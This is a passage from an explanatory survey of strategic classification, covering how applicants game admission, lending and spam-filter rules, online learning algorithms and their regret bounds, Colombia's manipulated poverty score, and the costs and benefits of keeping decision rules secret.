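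If there are places for half of all applicants, the required effort settles at 0.44, and 56% of the first group and 44% of the second get in. If there are places for only a fifth, it settles at 0.71, and 29% of the first group and 11% of the second get in. The stricter the selection, the more it magnifies a given difference in expectations. Celis and colleagues therefore consider two remedies, offering more places and raising the value the second group expects from a place, and work out when each is more cost-effective.

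### When a lottery increases effort

For one class of grants, the British Academy draws lots among all the proposals that meet a quality threshold, and the University of Amsterdam is using an unweighted lottery for its 2026/27 medical places. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) cites both and concludes that if the organiser can measure performance precisely and wants as much total effort as possible, the best design is a threshold with a lottery among everyone who meets it. This seems to contradict the table above.

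The main model in that paper assumes that all applicants are alike. Suppose there are places for half of them, a place is worth 100, and x units of effort cost x². If the best performers win, applicants keep raising their effort until winning takes 10 units, which cost 100. Half of them make this effort and the rest stay out, so the average is 5. If the organiser instead sets a threshold of about 7.07 units and gives everyone who reaches it a 50% chance of a place, both the chance and the effort are valued at 50. Everyone can then take part, and the average rises to about 7.07.

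The lottery gets more effort for the same total burden on applicants, because it spreads the effort over more people and the first units are the easiest. If every unit were equally hard, as each point is in the college example, the two designs would produce equal effort among identical applicants. When applicants start at different levels, a lottery among the top 80 mostly includes people who are already well above the threshold and don't need to make any effort. So whether a lottery raises or lowers effort depends on how much applicants differ and how quickly additional effort gets harder. The value of more effort depends on whether it produces anything useful. In the example with identical applicants, the total burden of their effort equals the full value of the places under either design.

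The result changes if luck has a large effect on measured performance. One more unit of effort then raises an applicant's chances only slightly, so people stop adding effort well before competition drives anyone out. A lottery would weaken their incentive further, so the organiser gets the most effort by choosing the best performers. Valvassori Bolgè finds that, if the aim is to maximise effort, the case for a lottery is stronger when the funder can judge proposals more precisely. Funders usually justify lotteries for the opposite reason, that they can't tell good proposals apart.

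Neither design in this model deals with a sharp fall in the cost of applying. Applications for the European Research Council's latest Starting Grants rose by 60.4% in a year, and Valvassori Bolgè notes that people have linked such surges to the use of AI, which might bring the cost of effort close to zero. In the college example, lowering the cost of effort makes competition more wasteful. If a point costs only 0.1 and scores have no upper limit, the cut-off rises to 154, and even the applicant who started at 99 has to gain 55 points. The hundred applicants' total spending rises from 55 to 397.5, for places worth 525 in total, and the same 50 people still get in. A head start matters less when points cost less, so applicants become more like the identical ones who spend everything.

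### When some people can climb more easily

Competition starts to harm the college when applicants differ in how easily they can raise their scores. In the earlier variant, half of the hundred applicants can gain 15 points and the other half only 5. Competition for 50 places still sets the cut-off at 60, so some unqualified applicants take places from qualified ones.

Sahoo and Wager allow for such differences. They describe a college that scores applicants by a weighted sum of their features and admits a fixed share each year. Applicants respond to the weights and last year's cut-off, and the college then sets the new cut-off at whatever score fills its places. In equilibrium, the cut-off stays the same from year to year, because when applicants respond to a cut-off of s, the share who score above s is exactly the share the college admits.

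Such a cut-off may not exist unless final scores are noisy enough. Suppose everyone starts at 50, half can get in, and scores are only slightly noisy. Each year, everyone aims a little above last year's cut-off to be safe, so the cut-off rises until it is too high to be worth reaching. Then everyone gives up, the cut-off falls back to about 50, and the climb starts again. With more noise, people's responses change gradually with the cut-off, as in Jagadeesan and colleagues' noisy response model.

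Sahoo and Wager proved that a unique equilibrium exists if the variance of the noise is above 0.24/α. Here admission is worth 1, and α measures how steeply the cost of each further change rises for the applicant for whom it rises most slowly. If the variance is above 0.48/α, the yearly process also converges to that equilibrium. With a finite number of applicants, the cut-off keeps fluctuating around its equilibrium value, but the fluctuations shrink as the number of applicants grows.

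The college wants the weights that produce the best results at equilibrium. Its payoff V is the average outcome across all applicants, for example how long they stay at college, counting zero for those it rejects. Changing the weights affects V in two ways. It changes applicants' scores and what they work on, even if the cut-off stays put. It also moves the cut-off, because the number of places is fixed, and this changes both who gets in and how hard people try. In symbols, with β for the weights,

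dV/dβ = ∂V/∂β + (∂V/∂s + ∂V/∂r) · ds/dβ

Here s is last year's cut-off, which people respond to, and r is this year's, which determines who gets in. At equilibrium, s and r are equal.

To estimate these effects, the college tells each applicant slightly different weights, chosen at random, and says it will raise or lower their score by a small amount. These differences average zero, so they barely move the cut-off. The college regresses outcomes and admissions on the differences to get the terms in the formula. It then adjusts the weights in the direction that raises V, lets the cut-off settle, and repeats.

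### Choosing 30% of American students

Sahoo and Wager use an invented population in their appendix to show what can go wrong when a college ignores how applicants respond to its rule. Half of the applicants are "naturals", who have high marks on two features, and half are "gamers", who start with lower marks but can raise the first very easily. The college can take 30% of applicants and wants those whose first feature was originally high. If it selects on that feature, only 35% of those admitted are naturals. The best rule raises this to 69% by putting most of the weight on the second feature, which is correlated with the first but harder to change.

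The main experiment used records of 14,915 students from a national survey that began in 1988. The features were four test scores and five average grades. Sahoo and Wager assumed that everyone could change their test scores easily, but that students from richer homes could change their grades more easily than others. They grouped the students into eight types, simulated a million applicants in each round, and compared three methods for a college that admits 30%. The figures are average payoffs at equilibrium:

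| What the college wants | Method that ignores responses | Method that ignores the moving cut-off | Method that accounts for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months enrolled in further study | 4.02 | 5.10 | 5.95 |
| High test scores before any response | 2.68 | 2.65 | 2.77 |
| Students from poorer homes | 1.63 | 1.71 | 2.71 |

Since rejected applicants count as zero, 5.95 is equivalent to about 20 months for each admitted student, compared with 17 and 13 under the other two methods. The two effects in the formula often had opposite signs and largely cancelled out, so a college that estimated only the first could greatly overestimate the benefit of changing a weight. For test scores, though, the gain was small, and the method that accounts for responses but not for the moving cut-off did no better than ignoring responses.

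The rules themselves are less attractive. To maximise months of enrolment, the method put a high weight on several grades. This favoured students from richer homes, who tended to enrol for longer and could raise their grades more easily. To find students from poorer homes, the method put negative weights on all five grades. It assumes that lowering a grade is as hard as raising it by the same amount, but real students could lower their grades by leaving exam questions blank. A college could also hardly announce that bad grades improve an applicant's chances.

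The simulation also treats all effort as gaming, because an applicant's outcome depends only on their type and whether they get in. Applicants responded according to the same kind of model that the method assumes, with enough noise to make the responses smooth. The results therefore show that ignoring the cut-off can make outcomes worse when the model is right, but not how often real admissions work this way.

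### Rankings without a cut-off

One person's response can harm others even when places are unlimited. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) adds such harms to the usual game, so that each person's payoff also depends on what others change. Another example is search results, where publishers rewrite their pages to rank higher and other publishers then rewrite theirs. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) models publishers who know the ranking function, and studies how the choice of function affects whether they eventually stop rewriting their pages.

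AI developers compete in a similar way on leaderboards that rank language models by how often people prefer their answers to other models' answers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) assumes that developers divide their investment among skills such as coding and mathematics, and that each tries to maximize its wins in these comparisons minus its costs.

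One of their examples has two developers and two equally important skills, with each developer four times as productive at a different skill. In equilibrium, each invests only in the skill it is better at. It wins two-thirds of comparisons on that skill and loses two-thirds on the other, so it wins half overall, the same as if neither had invested. The investments cancel out in the ranking, as they did for the college applicants, but here they also give users two better models, each good at a different skill.

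If developers are equally productive at the same skills, the game has an equilibrium in which they all build models with the same strengths. Data from LM Arena, a leaderboard based on comparisons between models, only partly match this outcome. Raman and colleagues found that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged behind competitors, and that the top of the ranking became more crowded. However, developers kept their advantages in particular categories.

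## Applicants who arrive one after another: repeated games

An online lender receives applications one at a time and can change its rule after each one. Unlike the lender that retrained every year, it doesn't have to wait for a whole population to respond, but it learns from only one applicant between changes. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) began the study of this version of the game. Each round has a new subject and follows the same order of moves as the basic game. The evaluator sees only the subject's changed features. After making its decision, it learns the subject's true label and can adjust the rule before the next round.

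In most of these models, the guarantees hold for any sequence of applicants, including one that an opponent picks to cause as many mistakes as possible. In the setting of Cohen and colleagues, an evaluator could accept everyone for a while to collect unaltered features. That is not enough here, because later applicants may be nothing like the first ones.

### Two kinds of regret

Some sequences are so hard that any rule would make many mistakes, so researchers compare the evaluator with the best single rule it could have used throughout. Stackelberg regret is the evaluator's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule, with subjects responding to each:

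Stackelberg regret = Σ ℓ(fₜ, Δₜ(fₜ)) − min over f of Σ ℓ(f, Δₜ(f))

Here fₜ is the rule in round t, Δₜ(f) is what that round's subject would present in response to rule f, and ℓ is the loss. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Ordinary regret, also called external regret, uses Δₜ(fₜ) in both terms. It compares rules on the features that people presented, as if they would have presented the same ones under any rule. Many standard algorithms keep ordinary regret low, but *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) showed that minimizing it can be the wrong goal.

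In their example, people have two features and can move a distance of up to 0.1. Rule A accepts anyone whose features add up to at least 1. Rule B accepts anyone whose second feature is at most half the first plus 0.25.

| Share of people | Original features | Qualified | Under rule A | Under rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.65 and 0.30 | Yes | Move and get in | Get in without moving |
| 15% | 0.60 and 0.60 | No | Get in without moving | Move and get in |
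| 5% | 0.80 and 0.90 | Yes | Get in without moving | Rejected |
| 5% | 0.40 and 0.50 | No | Move and get in | Move and get in |

Rule A makes 20 mistakes per hundred people and rule B makes 25, so A is better. But an evaluator that uses B will see data on which A appears to make 90. The largest group has no reason to change its features under B, and those features add up to only 0.95, so A would seem to reject the whole group. The evaluator therefore keeps B. Its ordinary regret is zero, but its Stackelberg regret grows by five mistakes per hundred people.

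An evaluator that uses A has the opposite problem. On the data that A produces, B appears to make only five mistakes per hundred, so A's ordinary regret grows by 15. No sequence of these two rules keeps both kinds of regret low. The college that stopped at a pass mark of 55 had a milder version of this problem, since a mark of 60 would have had no regret of either kind.

### When small steps lead to a good rule

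Dong and colleagues looked for conditions under which an evaluator can find a good rule by making small adjustments. They wanted the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped) in the rule's weights, so that adjustments that reduce the loss always lead towards its minimum.

The main example is a spam filter. Spammers want the highest possible score, even if a lower one would get them through. The evaluator knows neither their original features nor their costs, which may differ from one spammer to the next. With one feature, a weight of β and a quadratic cost, a spammer moves from x to x + β/c, as people did in the Kenyan model, and scores βx + β²/c. This score curves upwards as a function of β. The loss is convex and increases with the spammer's score, so it also curves upwards as a function of β.

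Dong and colleagues proved this for any convex cost that depends only on the change a spammer makes and grows more than proportionally with the size of that change. If the cost were proportional to the size, a spammer would either change nothing or have no reason to stop.

In Dong and colleagues' model, legitimate senders don't respond to the filter. If they did, the best filter might be accurate only if honest people also disguised their emails, which Dong and colleagues considered undesirable. The loss also might not be bowl-shaped. A legitimate sender's score should be high, so the loss falls as the score rises. If such a sender started at x = 0 and responded as spammers do, the loss would be highest at β = 0 and would fall on both sides.

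The evaluator still has to find out which change to the weights would reduce its loss. It knows the loss of the filter it used, but not how the spammer would have responded to a slightly different one. So it adds a small random change to the weights before publishing them, then moves the weights in the opposite direction by an amount proportional to the loss that follows. Any single step may go the wrong way, but on average the steps go in the direction that reduces the loss. When a legitimate email arrives, the evaluator can calculate the slope of the loss directly.

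If a fixed share of senders are spammers, the regret grows at most like T to the power ¾, where T is the number of emails. If there are no spammers, it grows like √T. Ignoring constants, the regret after 10,000 emails is at most 1,000 with spammers and 100 without them. With spammers, halving the bound on average regret per email takes sixteen times as many emails.

### Learning about rules without trying them

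As Podimata explains, people in Chen and colleagues' model get a fixed benefit from acceptance, whereas people in Dong and colleagues' model want to be as far past the boundary as possible. A fixed benefit is more realistic for college applicants, but it makes the loss jump, because people stop trying as soon as the boundary is out of reach.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm relies on the limit to how far people can move. Suppose applicants can change their score by up to 10 points either way, and one presents a 62. Their original score was between 52 and 72, so under any other rule they would have presented something between 42 and 82. The college would have accepted them with any pass mark of 42 or below and rejected them with any pass mark above 82. Once it learns whether they were qualified, it knows whether each of those pass marks would have led to the wrong decision, even though it never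 tried them.

The algorithm cuts the range of possible marks into pieces at 42 and 82. All marks within a piece have the same record so far, so the algorithm can treat them as one option. In each round it picks a piece at random, favouring large pieces and those with few estimated mistakes, and announces a random mark from it. Each applicant's score can cut the pieces further. With several features, the pieces become many-sided regions in the space of weights.

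The regret grows like √T, multiplied by factors that depend on the size of the smallest piece. Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. But the size of the smallest piece depends on who applies, and Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) point out in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that for some sequences of applicants the bound becomes proportional to T, which guarantees nothing. The volumes of the pieces are also very hard to calculate when there are many features.

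In simulations with 1,000 rounds, the algorithm beat EXP3, a standard algorithm that learns only about the rule it has just used. Its advantage came from using a known limit on how far applicants could move, and it performed worse as that limit grew. The simulated applicants had only two features and followed the model exactly.

### The strategic perceptron

If some linear rule separates qualified from unqualified people on their original features, the evaluator may be able to stop making mistakes. The perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, does this when nobody games the rule. It keeps a list of weights w and accepts a person with features x if the weighted sum w·x is at least zero. If it wrongly rejects someone, it adds their features to the weights, and if it wrongly accepts someone, it subtracts them.

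*The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which gaming causes the perceptron algorithm to make mistakes forever. Ben, who is qualified, has features (0, −1). Cora, who is not, has features (−0.5, −1). Each can move their features by up to 0.5. Suppose the weights are (1, 0), so the rule accepts anyone whose first feature is at least zero. Cora moves to (0, −1) and is accepted. The algorithm corrects for this mistake by subtracting those features from the weights, which changes them to (1, 1). Ben is now too far from the boundary to reach it, so the algorithm wrongly rejects him, adds his features and returns to (1, 0). If the two keep applying in turn, every later decision is also a mistake. Yet weights of (1, 0.5) would classify both correctly, because Ben could reach the boundary and Cora could not.

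The strategic perceptron makes two changes. First, it shifts the boundary out by α, the furthest anyone will move. In the example, it accepts only people whose first feature is at least 0.5. Ben moves and gets in, Cora can't, and the mistakes stop.

Second, the algorithm corrects the features it learns from. An unqualified person who is accepted and is exactly on the boundary has probably moved there, but the evaluator can't tell how far. The algorithm therefore moves them back by the full distance α before subtracting their features. If they moved less than α, this makes them look less qualified than they were, which does no harm because they are unqualified. The algorithm uses qualified people's features as they are, for a similar reason.

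If every original point lies within a distance R of the origin, and a boundary through the origin separates the two groups with a margin m on each side, the number of mistakes is at most

((R + α)/m)²

With R = 1, α = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the limit is 225 mistakes, compared with 100 for the ordinary perceptron when nobody games the rule. The limit doesn't depend on how many people apply.

The proof tracks the weight vector's component in the right direction and its squared length. Each mistake adds at least m to the component and at most (R + α)² to the squared length. After M mistakes, the component is at least Mm and the length is at most (R + α)√M. The component can't exceed the length, so Mm ≤ (R + α)√M, which gives the formula.

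The evaluator doesn't have to know α in advance. It can find α by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, which increases the number of mistakes by a logarithmic factor. If it overestimates α, it may see someone stop in a band just short of the boundary, where nobody would have a reason to be if the estimate were right. If it underestimates α by too much, it makes more mistakes than the formula allows. People may also differ in how far they can move, by up to half the margin. These results are for straight-line distance, but *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) gives a version of the algorithm for other measures of distance.

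### When a majority vote fails

An evaluator may have a list of candidate rules that are not linear. If one of the rules is perfect and nobody games, the evaluator can use the halving algorithm, which follows the majority of the remaining rules. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a list of 1,000 rules leads to at most nine mistakes.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, show that taking a majority vote among candidate rules can fail completely when people respond. Their evaluator knows the manipulation graph, which lists the feature profiles people can change from and to. Suppose people with a basic profile can change to any of ten special ones, and each of ten candidate rules accepts a different special profile and nothing else. A qualified person with the basic profile arrives. Any of the ten rules would have accepted them,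 because they would have changed to the profile that rule accepts. But each special profile gets only one vote out of ten, so the majority vote accepts no one. The evaluator wrongly rejects the person and can't eliminate any of the rules, since each would have been correct. If people like this keep arriving, the evaluator makes the same mistake every time.

The evaluator can fix this by requiring fewer votes. If each profile can turn into at most k others, the evaluator accepts any profile that at least 1/(k + 2) of the remaining candidates accept. In the example, the threshold is one vote in twelve, so the evaluator accepts all ten special profiles.

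Every mistake now removes at least 1/(k + 2) of the candidates. If the evaluator wrongly accepts someone, every candidate that accepts the profile they presented must be wrong, and these make up at least 1/(k + 2) of the candidates. If it wrongly rejects someone, they are still at their original profile, because nobody changes their profile just to be rejected. Each of the k + 1 or fewer profiles open to them was accepted by less than 1/(k + 2) of the candidates, so at least 1/(k + 2) of the candidates accept none of those profiles, and all of these must be wrong.

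With |H| candidates, the evaluator therefore makes at most (k + 2)·ln|H| mistakes. For 1,000 candidates and ten possible moves, the limit is 82 mistakes, compared with nine without gaming. Any such limit for an algorithm that doesn't randomise must depend to some extent on k. In the example, an opponent can always find a person whom the current rule misclassifies but at least nine of the ten candidates would classify correctly, so the evaluator may make nine mistakes before finding the perfect candidate. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) studies the fewest mistakes that an algorithm that doesn't randomise can guarantee for a given graph and set of candidates, including infinite sets.

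If no candidate rule is perfect, k also multiplies the number of mistakes the best one makes. An evaluator that doesn't randomise can be forced to make k times as many mistakes as the best rule, so its Stackelberg regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Accepting everyone now and then

An evaluator that picks its rule at random in each round can avoid this multiplication by k, as long as it reveals the rule before the applicant responds. It can then occasionally announce that it will accept everyone, which lets it see that applicant's true features and work out how every candidate rule would have done. If it kept its choice secret, applicants would respond to their overall odds of acceptance, and the multiplication could return.

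Accepting everyone leads to many mistakes if many applicants are unqualified. With Ahmadi and colleagues' method, regret over T rounds can grow like T^(3/4) when an opponent chooses each applicant in response to earlier rounds. Hutton and colleagues reduced this to √(T·log|H|), where |H| is the number of candidate rules. This is the best possible rate even without gaming. Ignoring the dependence on |H|, regret after a million rounds would be about 1,000 instead of 32,000.

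The improvement comes from also learning from rejections. A rejected person hasn't moved, so the evaluator sees their true features and can check every rule on its list against them. It therefore doesn't have to accept everyone as often. But Hutton and colleagues proved that it can't stop doing so entirely, because an evaluator that may use only the rules on its list can have much higher regret if the list is long compared with the number of rounds.

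They also found that randomising helps in a short game when one candidate rule is perfect. The evaluator usually applies a rule picked at random from those not yet eliminated, and occasionally accepts everyone. If few of the remaining rules would get the next person wrong, a random pick is probably right. If many would, accepting everyone lets the evaluator eliminate many of them. The expected number of mistakes is at most on the order of √(T·log|H|).

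In a long game the advantage can disappear. Suppose an unqualified person can imitate a profile accepted by any candidate rule, except the one profile that the perfect rule accepts. Each wrong guess lets this person in and eliminates only the rule just tried. With n candidate rules, the expected number of mistakes for any algorithm is then on the order of n or √T, whichever is smaller. Trying the rules one after another leads to fewer than n mistakes.

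### Learning only from the loans it makes

The models so far assume that the evaluator learns everyone's label, even the labels of people it rejected. A lender can't do this, because only people who get a loan can repay it or default. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies this problem when applicants can also game the rule. The name comes from earlier work on sorting apples, where the only way to find out whether an apple is rotten is to taste it. The two problems make each other worse because the lender learns only from people it accepts, who are also the people with a reason to have changed their features.

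The lender's profit on a loan depends linearly on the applicant's original features, with unknown weights, and applicants can change their features by up to a distance δ. The benchmark is the best rule the lender could have used if everyone had been truthful, which is a stricter test than Stackelberg regret.

Their main algorithm shifts its boundary to allow for gaming and learns only from applicants who have certainly not moved, such as those so far past the boundary that they had no reason to change anything. If applicants are varied enough, the regret grows like √T. But the bound also contains a factor of roughly (1 − δ)⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of features. With features scaled so that everyone starts at a distance of 1 from the origin, this factor is about 1,000 for δ = 0.5 and ten features.

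Harris and colleagues also consider a simpler method, in which the lender gives everyone a loan for a fixed number of rounds and then uses what it has learned. Its regret grows faster, like d·T^⅔, but without the large factor. Going by these formulas alone, the simpler method has the smaller regret bound in this example until more than a trillion people have applied. A third algorithm works even when an opponent chooses the applicants, but with ten features its regret grows almost in proportion to the number of applicants, and it needs an enormous amount of computation.

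Lenders that retrain on whole populations also don't see outcomes for the applicants they reject. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how they can use those applicants' features, which they do see, to avoid learning only from the people they accepted.

### Applicants who come back

The algorithms described above assume that people think only about the current round. Several of them treat a rejection as proof that the person hasn't moved, or at least that they couldn't have got in. Someone who expects to apply again may move even when it won't get them accepted this time, or accept a rejection they could have avoided.

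Suppose a lender has a pass mark of 55 and lowers it to 50 if it rejects a firm that turns out to be sound. A sound firm has a score of 50. As in the college example, each extra point costs 1 and a loan is worth 10.5. The firm has to pay for the points again every time it applies. If it wants ten loans and raises its score each time, it gains 5.5 per loan, or 55 in total. If it doesn't raise its score the first time, it loses that loan, but the lender concludes that its mark was too high and lowers it to 50. The firm then gets the other nine loans at no cost, for a total gain of 94.5.

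With only two loans, the trick would earn the firm 10.5 instead of 11. The lender can also make the trick unprofitable by reacting slowly. If the lower mark applied only from the tenth loan, the firm would gain 54.5 by misleading the lender and 55 by responding honestly to the mark. But a lender that reacts slowly also takes longer to correct its real mistakes. Ahmadi and colleagues cite work by Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) on such forward-looking, or non-myopic, subjects.

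Applicants' foresight can also help the evaluator, because real learning lasts longer than the effects of gaming. Harris, Heidari and Wu (2021) modelled a person who is scored repeatedly by regression, wants the highest total score, and benefits from effort that accumulates. In their model, people don't forget what they have learned, and they value later rewards as much as immediate ones. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) adds both forgetting and impatience.

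In this newer model, a point gained by cheating costs c⁻ and helps only once. A point gained by studying costs more, c⁺, but a fraction γ of it remains for the next test. The student values a benefit at the next test β times as much as the same benefit now. Gaining one more point by studying today spares the student from studying for γ points next time, which is worth βγc⁺ today. The net cost of gaining a point by studying is therefore (1 − βγ)c⁺. If this exceeds c⁻, the student will never study, whatever the evaluator does.

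Suppose cheating takes 1 unit of effort per point, studying takes 3, and students retain 90% of what they learn. If there were only one test, every student would cheat. If there are many tests and β = 0.9, studying effectively takes 0.57 units per point, so the right tests can make it worthwhile. If β = 0.5, studying effectively takes 1.65 units, which is more than cheating, so students never study.

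### Promotion and relegation

Huang and colleagues then ask how to design the tests. In their model, a student moves through a series of levels, each with a higher reward than the last. The student moves up with a high enough score, moves down with a score that is too low, and otherwise stays at the same level. Students at higher levels also get a "leg-up", a boost to their real ability from better teaching or other resources.

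With two levels, the outcome depends on the mark for the upper one. If the mark is very low, the leg-up is larger than what a student at that mark forgets between tests. With a leg-up of 1 point and 10% forgetting, this happens at any mark below 10. Under certain conditions, students then study a little at most and cheat to make up the difference, because they know the leg-up will later carry them past the mark. If the mark is very high, keeping up the required ability takes too much effort, and students cheat or give up. For a range of marks in between, students already close to the mark study, those further away may cheat, and those furthest away do nothing.

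A single high mark therefore can't get a beginner to study, but a series of marks can if each is close enough to the one before. Huang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a series can take a student to any level through honest effort alone. This is possible because, at each new level, the leg-up makes higher marks worth reaching.

A real test can't measure ability perfectly, and Huang and colleagues allow for this in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*. Their evaluator estimates the probability p that a student meets the standard, and makes no decision with probability 4p(1 − p), which leaves the student at the same level. This always happens at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, the student has a 58% chance of promotion, a 6% chance of relegation and a 36% chance of staying.

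Students in this model also forget, but they get no leg-up. The analysis compares students who never cheat with students who never study. Both choose how much effort to make by looking only at the next decision. A student free to choose between studying and cheating on that basis would always cheat, because it is easier. But if the tests get harder in small steps, never cheating can leave students better off in the long run. With other sequences of tests, cheating leaves them better off, and completely unqualified people can reach very high levels.

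Both models follow one student at a time, and the evaluator has to know how much effort each action takes that student, how quickly the student forgets and, in the first model, how patient the student is. A real class contains students with β = 0.9 and others with β = 0.5. The evaluator can design a series of marks that gets the first group to study, but the second group will cheat whenever a promotion is worth the effort, and the two groups' scores will look the same.

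## A poverty score in Colombia: hidden, leaked and random rules

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a score to decide which families could get subsidised health insurance. Municipal staff went door to door asking about housing, utilities, education, income and the people in each household. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0, for the poorest, to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less were eligible. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) studied how local politicians exploited this system and how their methods changed once officials knew the formula.

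At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before mayoral elections. Sometime after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people had scores just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. Scores calculated from national household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003 show no such gap. No benefits depended on those surveys, so people had no reason to lie in them.

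Much of the cheating seems to have happened after the interviews. In a 2010 draft of the paper, Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% had scores below 47. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. In most of the country's records the score matched the answers, so officials had rarely typed in a lower score without changing the answers. They needed answers that would produce a lower score, and they could use the formula to find them.

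By a rough estimate, three million people in a country of 40 million had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003. This cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover leave open whether it did harm overall. Officials only lowered scores, so more people got insurance, and some of them may have needed it.

Around the time officials learned the formula, people were also learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which gave politicians more to gain from lowering scores. The officials who learned the formula also controlled the data, like the New York teachers who knew the pass marks and graded the exams. The case is therefore stronger evidence against giving a formula to people who can alter the records than against telling the public. For its second census, which started in 2003, the government wrote a new questionnaire and kept the formula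 secret, but Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents manipulation by individuals in that census.

### The price of opacity

An evaluator might keep its rule secret because people can't aim at a target they don't know. In the Kenyan experiment, disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. But secret rules can leak. In Germany, a crowdsourced project collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. Secrecy also stops a raised standard, like the college's mark of 60, from working, because qualified people need to know what to aim for.

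Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measured this problem. Let err(f, g) be the evaluator's error rate when it applies rule f but people respond as if the rule were g. If their guess is f̂, the price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

A positive price means that the evaluator would make fewer errors if it published the rule.

Suppose the college with a hundred applicants keeps its pass mark secret. As before, applicants can gain up to ten points, and those at 50 or above are qualified. The table shows the college's errors when all applicants make the same guess about the pass mark.

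| Real mark | Guess is 2 too low | Guess is right, or mark is public | Guess is 2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

If the mark is 60 and applicants guess 58, those who start between 50 and 57 raise their scores only to 58, and those at 58 and 59 do nothing because they think they already pass. All ten of these qualified applicants fail, so the price of opacity is 0.10, even though the two marks give different results for only two of the hundred original scores. If applicants guess 62 instead, only those at 50 and 51 give up, so guessing too high does less damage.

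With a mark of 50, the price is negative, meaning that a college that has not planned for gaming does better if applicants misjudge its mark. If they guess 48, the college makes no errors and qualified applicants need no coaching, which is better than announcing a mark of 60. But this lasts only until rejected applicants who reached 48 tell the next ones to aim higher.

Ghalme and colleagues proved a general condition for a positive price. Hiding a rule can only turn acceptances into rejections. If someone can reach acceptance at a price worth paying, they will do so when they know the rule, and a wrong guess never gets them to pay more than acceptance is worth. Let E be the share of people who are rejected only because the rule is secret. The price of opacity is the qualified part of E minus the unqualified part. The unqualified part would all have been errors under the public rule, so it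 can't exceed err(f, f). Therefore

price of opacity ≥ E − 2·err(f, f)

and the price is positive whenever secrecy turns away more than twice as many people as the public rule would misjudge.

In one simulation, scores followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. People at 0 or above were qualified, and anyone could raise their score by up to 2 points, so the best pass mark was 2. The price of opacity, meaning the extra error from hiding the rule, was about 0.5 when each person had seen only a few past decisions. It levelled off at about 0.3 once they had seen around 100, even though their guesses of the pass mark were then almost right. Almost 48% of the population started between 0 and 2, and all of them failed if they aimed slightly below 2.

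Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a platform where people lend to each other. Simulated applicants could change six features, such as how much of their card limit they used. When they knew the rule, the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues was about as accurate as an ordinary method on unaltered data, which scored 84%. When they had to infer the rule from a few past decisions, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, and with 4,096 decisions it was still about 4 points lower. One simulated applicant would have been approved without changing anything. All but one of her contacts on the platform had been refused, and she misjudged the rule so badly that her changes got her rejected.

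The labels in this test were the platform's own risk ratings, so the test does not measure how many good borrowers a real lender would lose. The lender chose its rule as if everyone would know it, then hid it. Ghalme and colleagues show that an evaluator can instead plan for people's guesses if it knows how they will guess, though they consider this less realistic. In Kenya, by contrast, nobody had to change their behaviour to get an accurate score, which may be why secrecy helped there.

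### Revealing part of a rule

An evaluator can also reveal only part of its rule. A technology firm might tell candidates that an interview will cover lists and binary trees, or a lender might say that it ignores collateral. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), people start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible rule is. The evaluator then announces a list of rules that must include the real one. People discard any rule that isn't on the list, keep the relative odds of those that are, and choose their features by weighing the chance of acceptance against the money or effort needed to change them.

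In one of their examples, rescaled here, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. People who start at 95 or above are qualified, raising a score by one point costs 1, and acceptance is worth 50. If the college publishes its mark, its best choice is 100. Everyone who starts above 50 then reaches the mark, so the college wrongly admits the 45% of the population who start between 50 and 95.

Now suppose the mark is 100 but applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 90. Going from 90 to 100 would raise their chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points, which is worth 5 points of effort. Only people who start above 95 can reach 100 with less effort than that, so only they get in and the college makes no errors.

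In this case the college could say nothing. But suppose applicants thought there was a 50% chance that the mark was 50, a 45% chance that it was 90, and a 5% chance that it was 100. Moving from 90 to 100 would then be worth only 2.5 points of effort, so qualified people between 95 and 97.5 would stay where they are and fail. The college could restore the earlier odds by announcing only that the mark is at least 90, and this partial disclosure would get every decision right. Saying nothing would lead to errors on 2.5% of people, and full disclosure would lead to errors on 45%.

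The method works because applicants believe something false, even though everything the college says is true. The 45% of the population who start between 45 and 90 all put in the effort to reach 90 and are then rejected. The accuracy measure doesn't count this wasted effort. They would also be unlikely to believe in a mark of 90 the following year.

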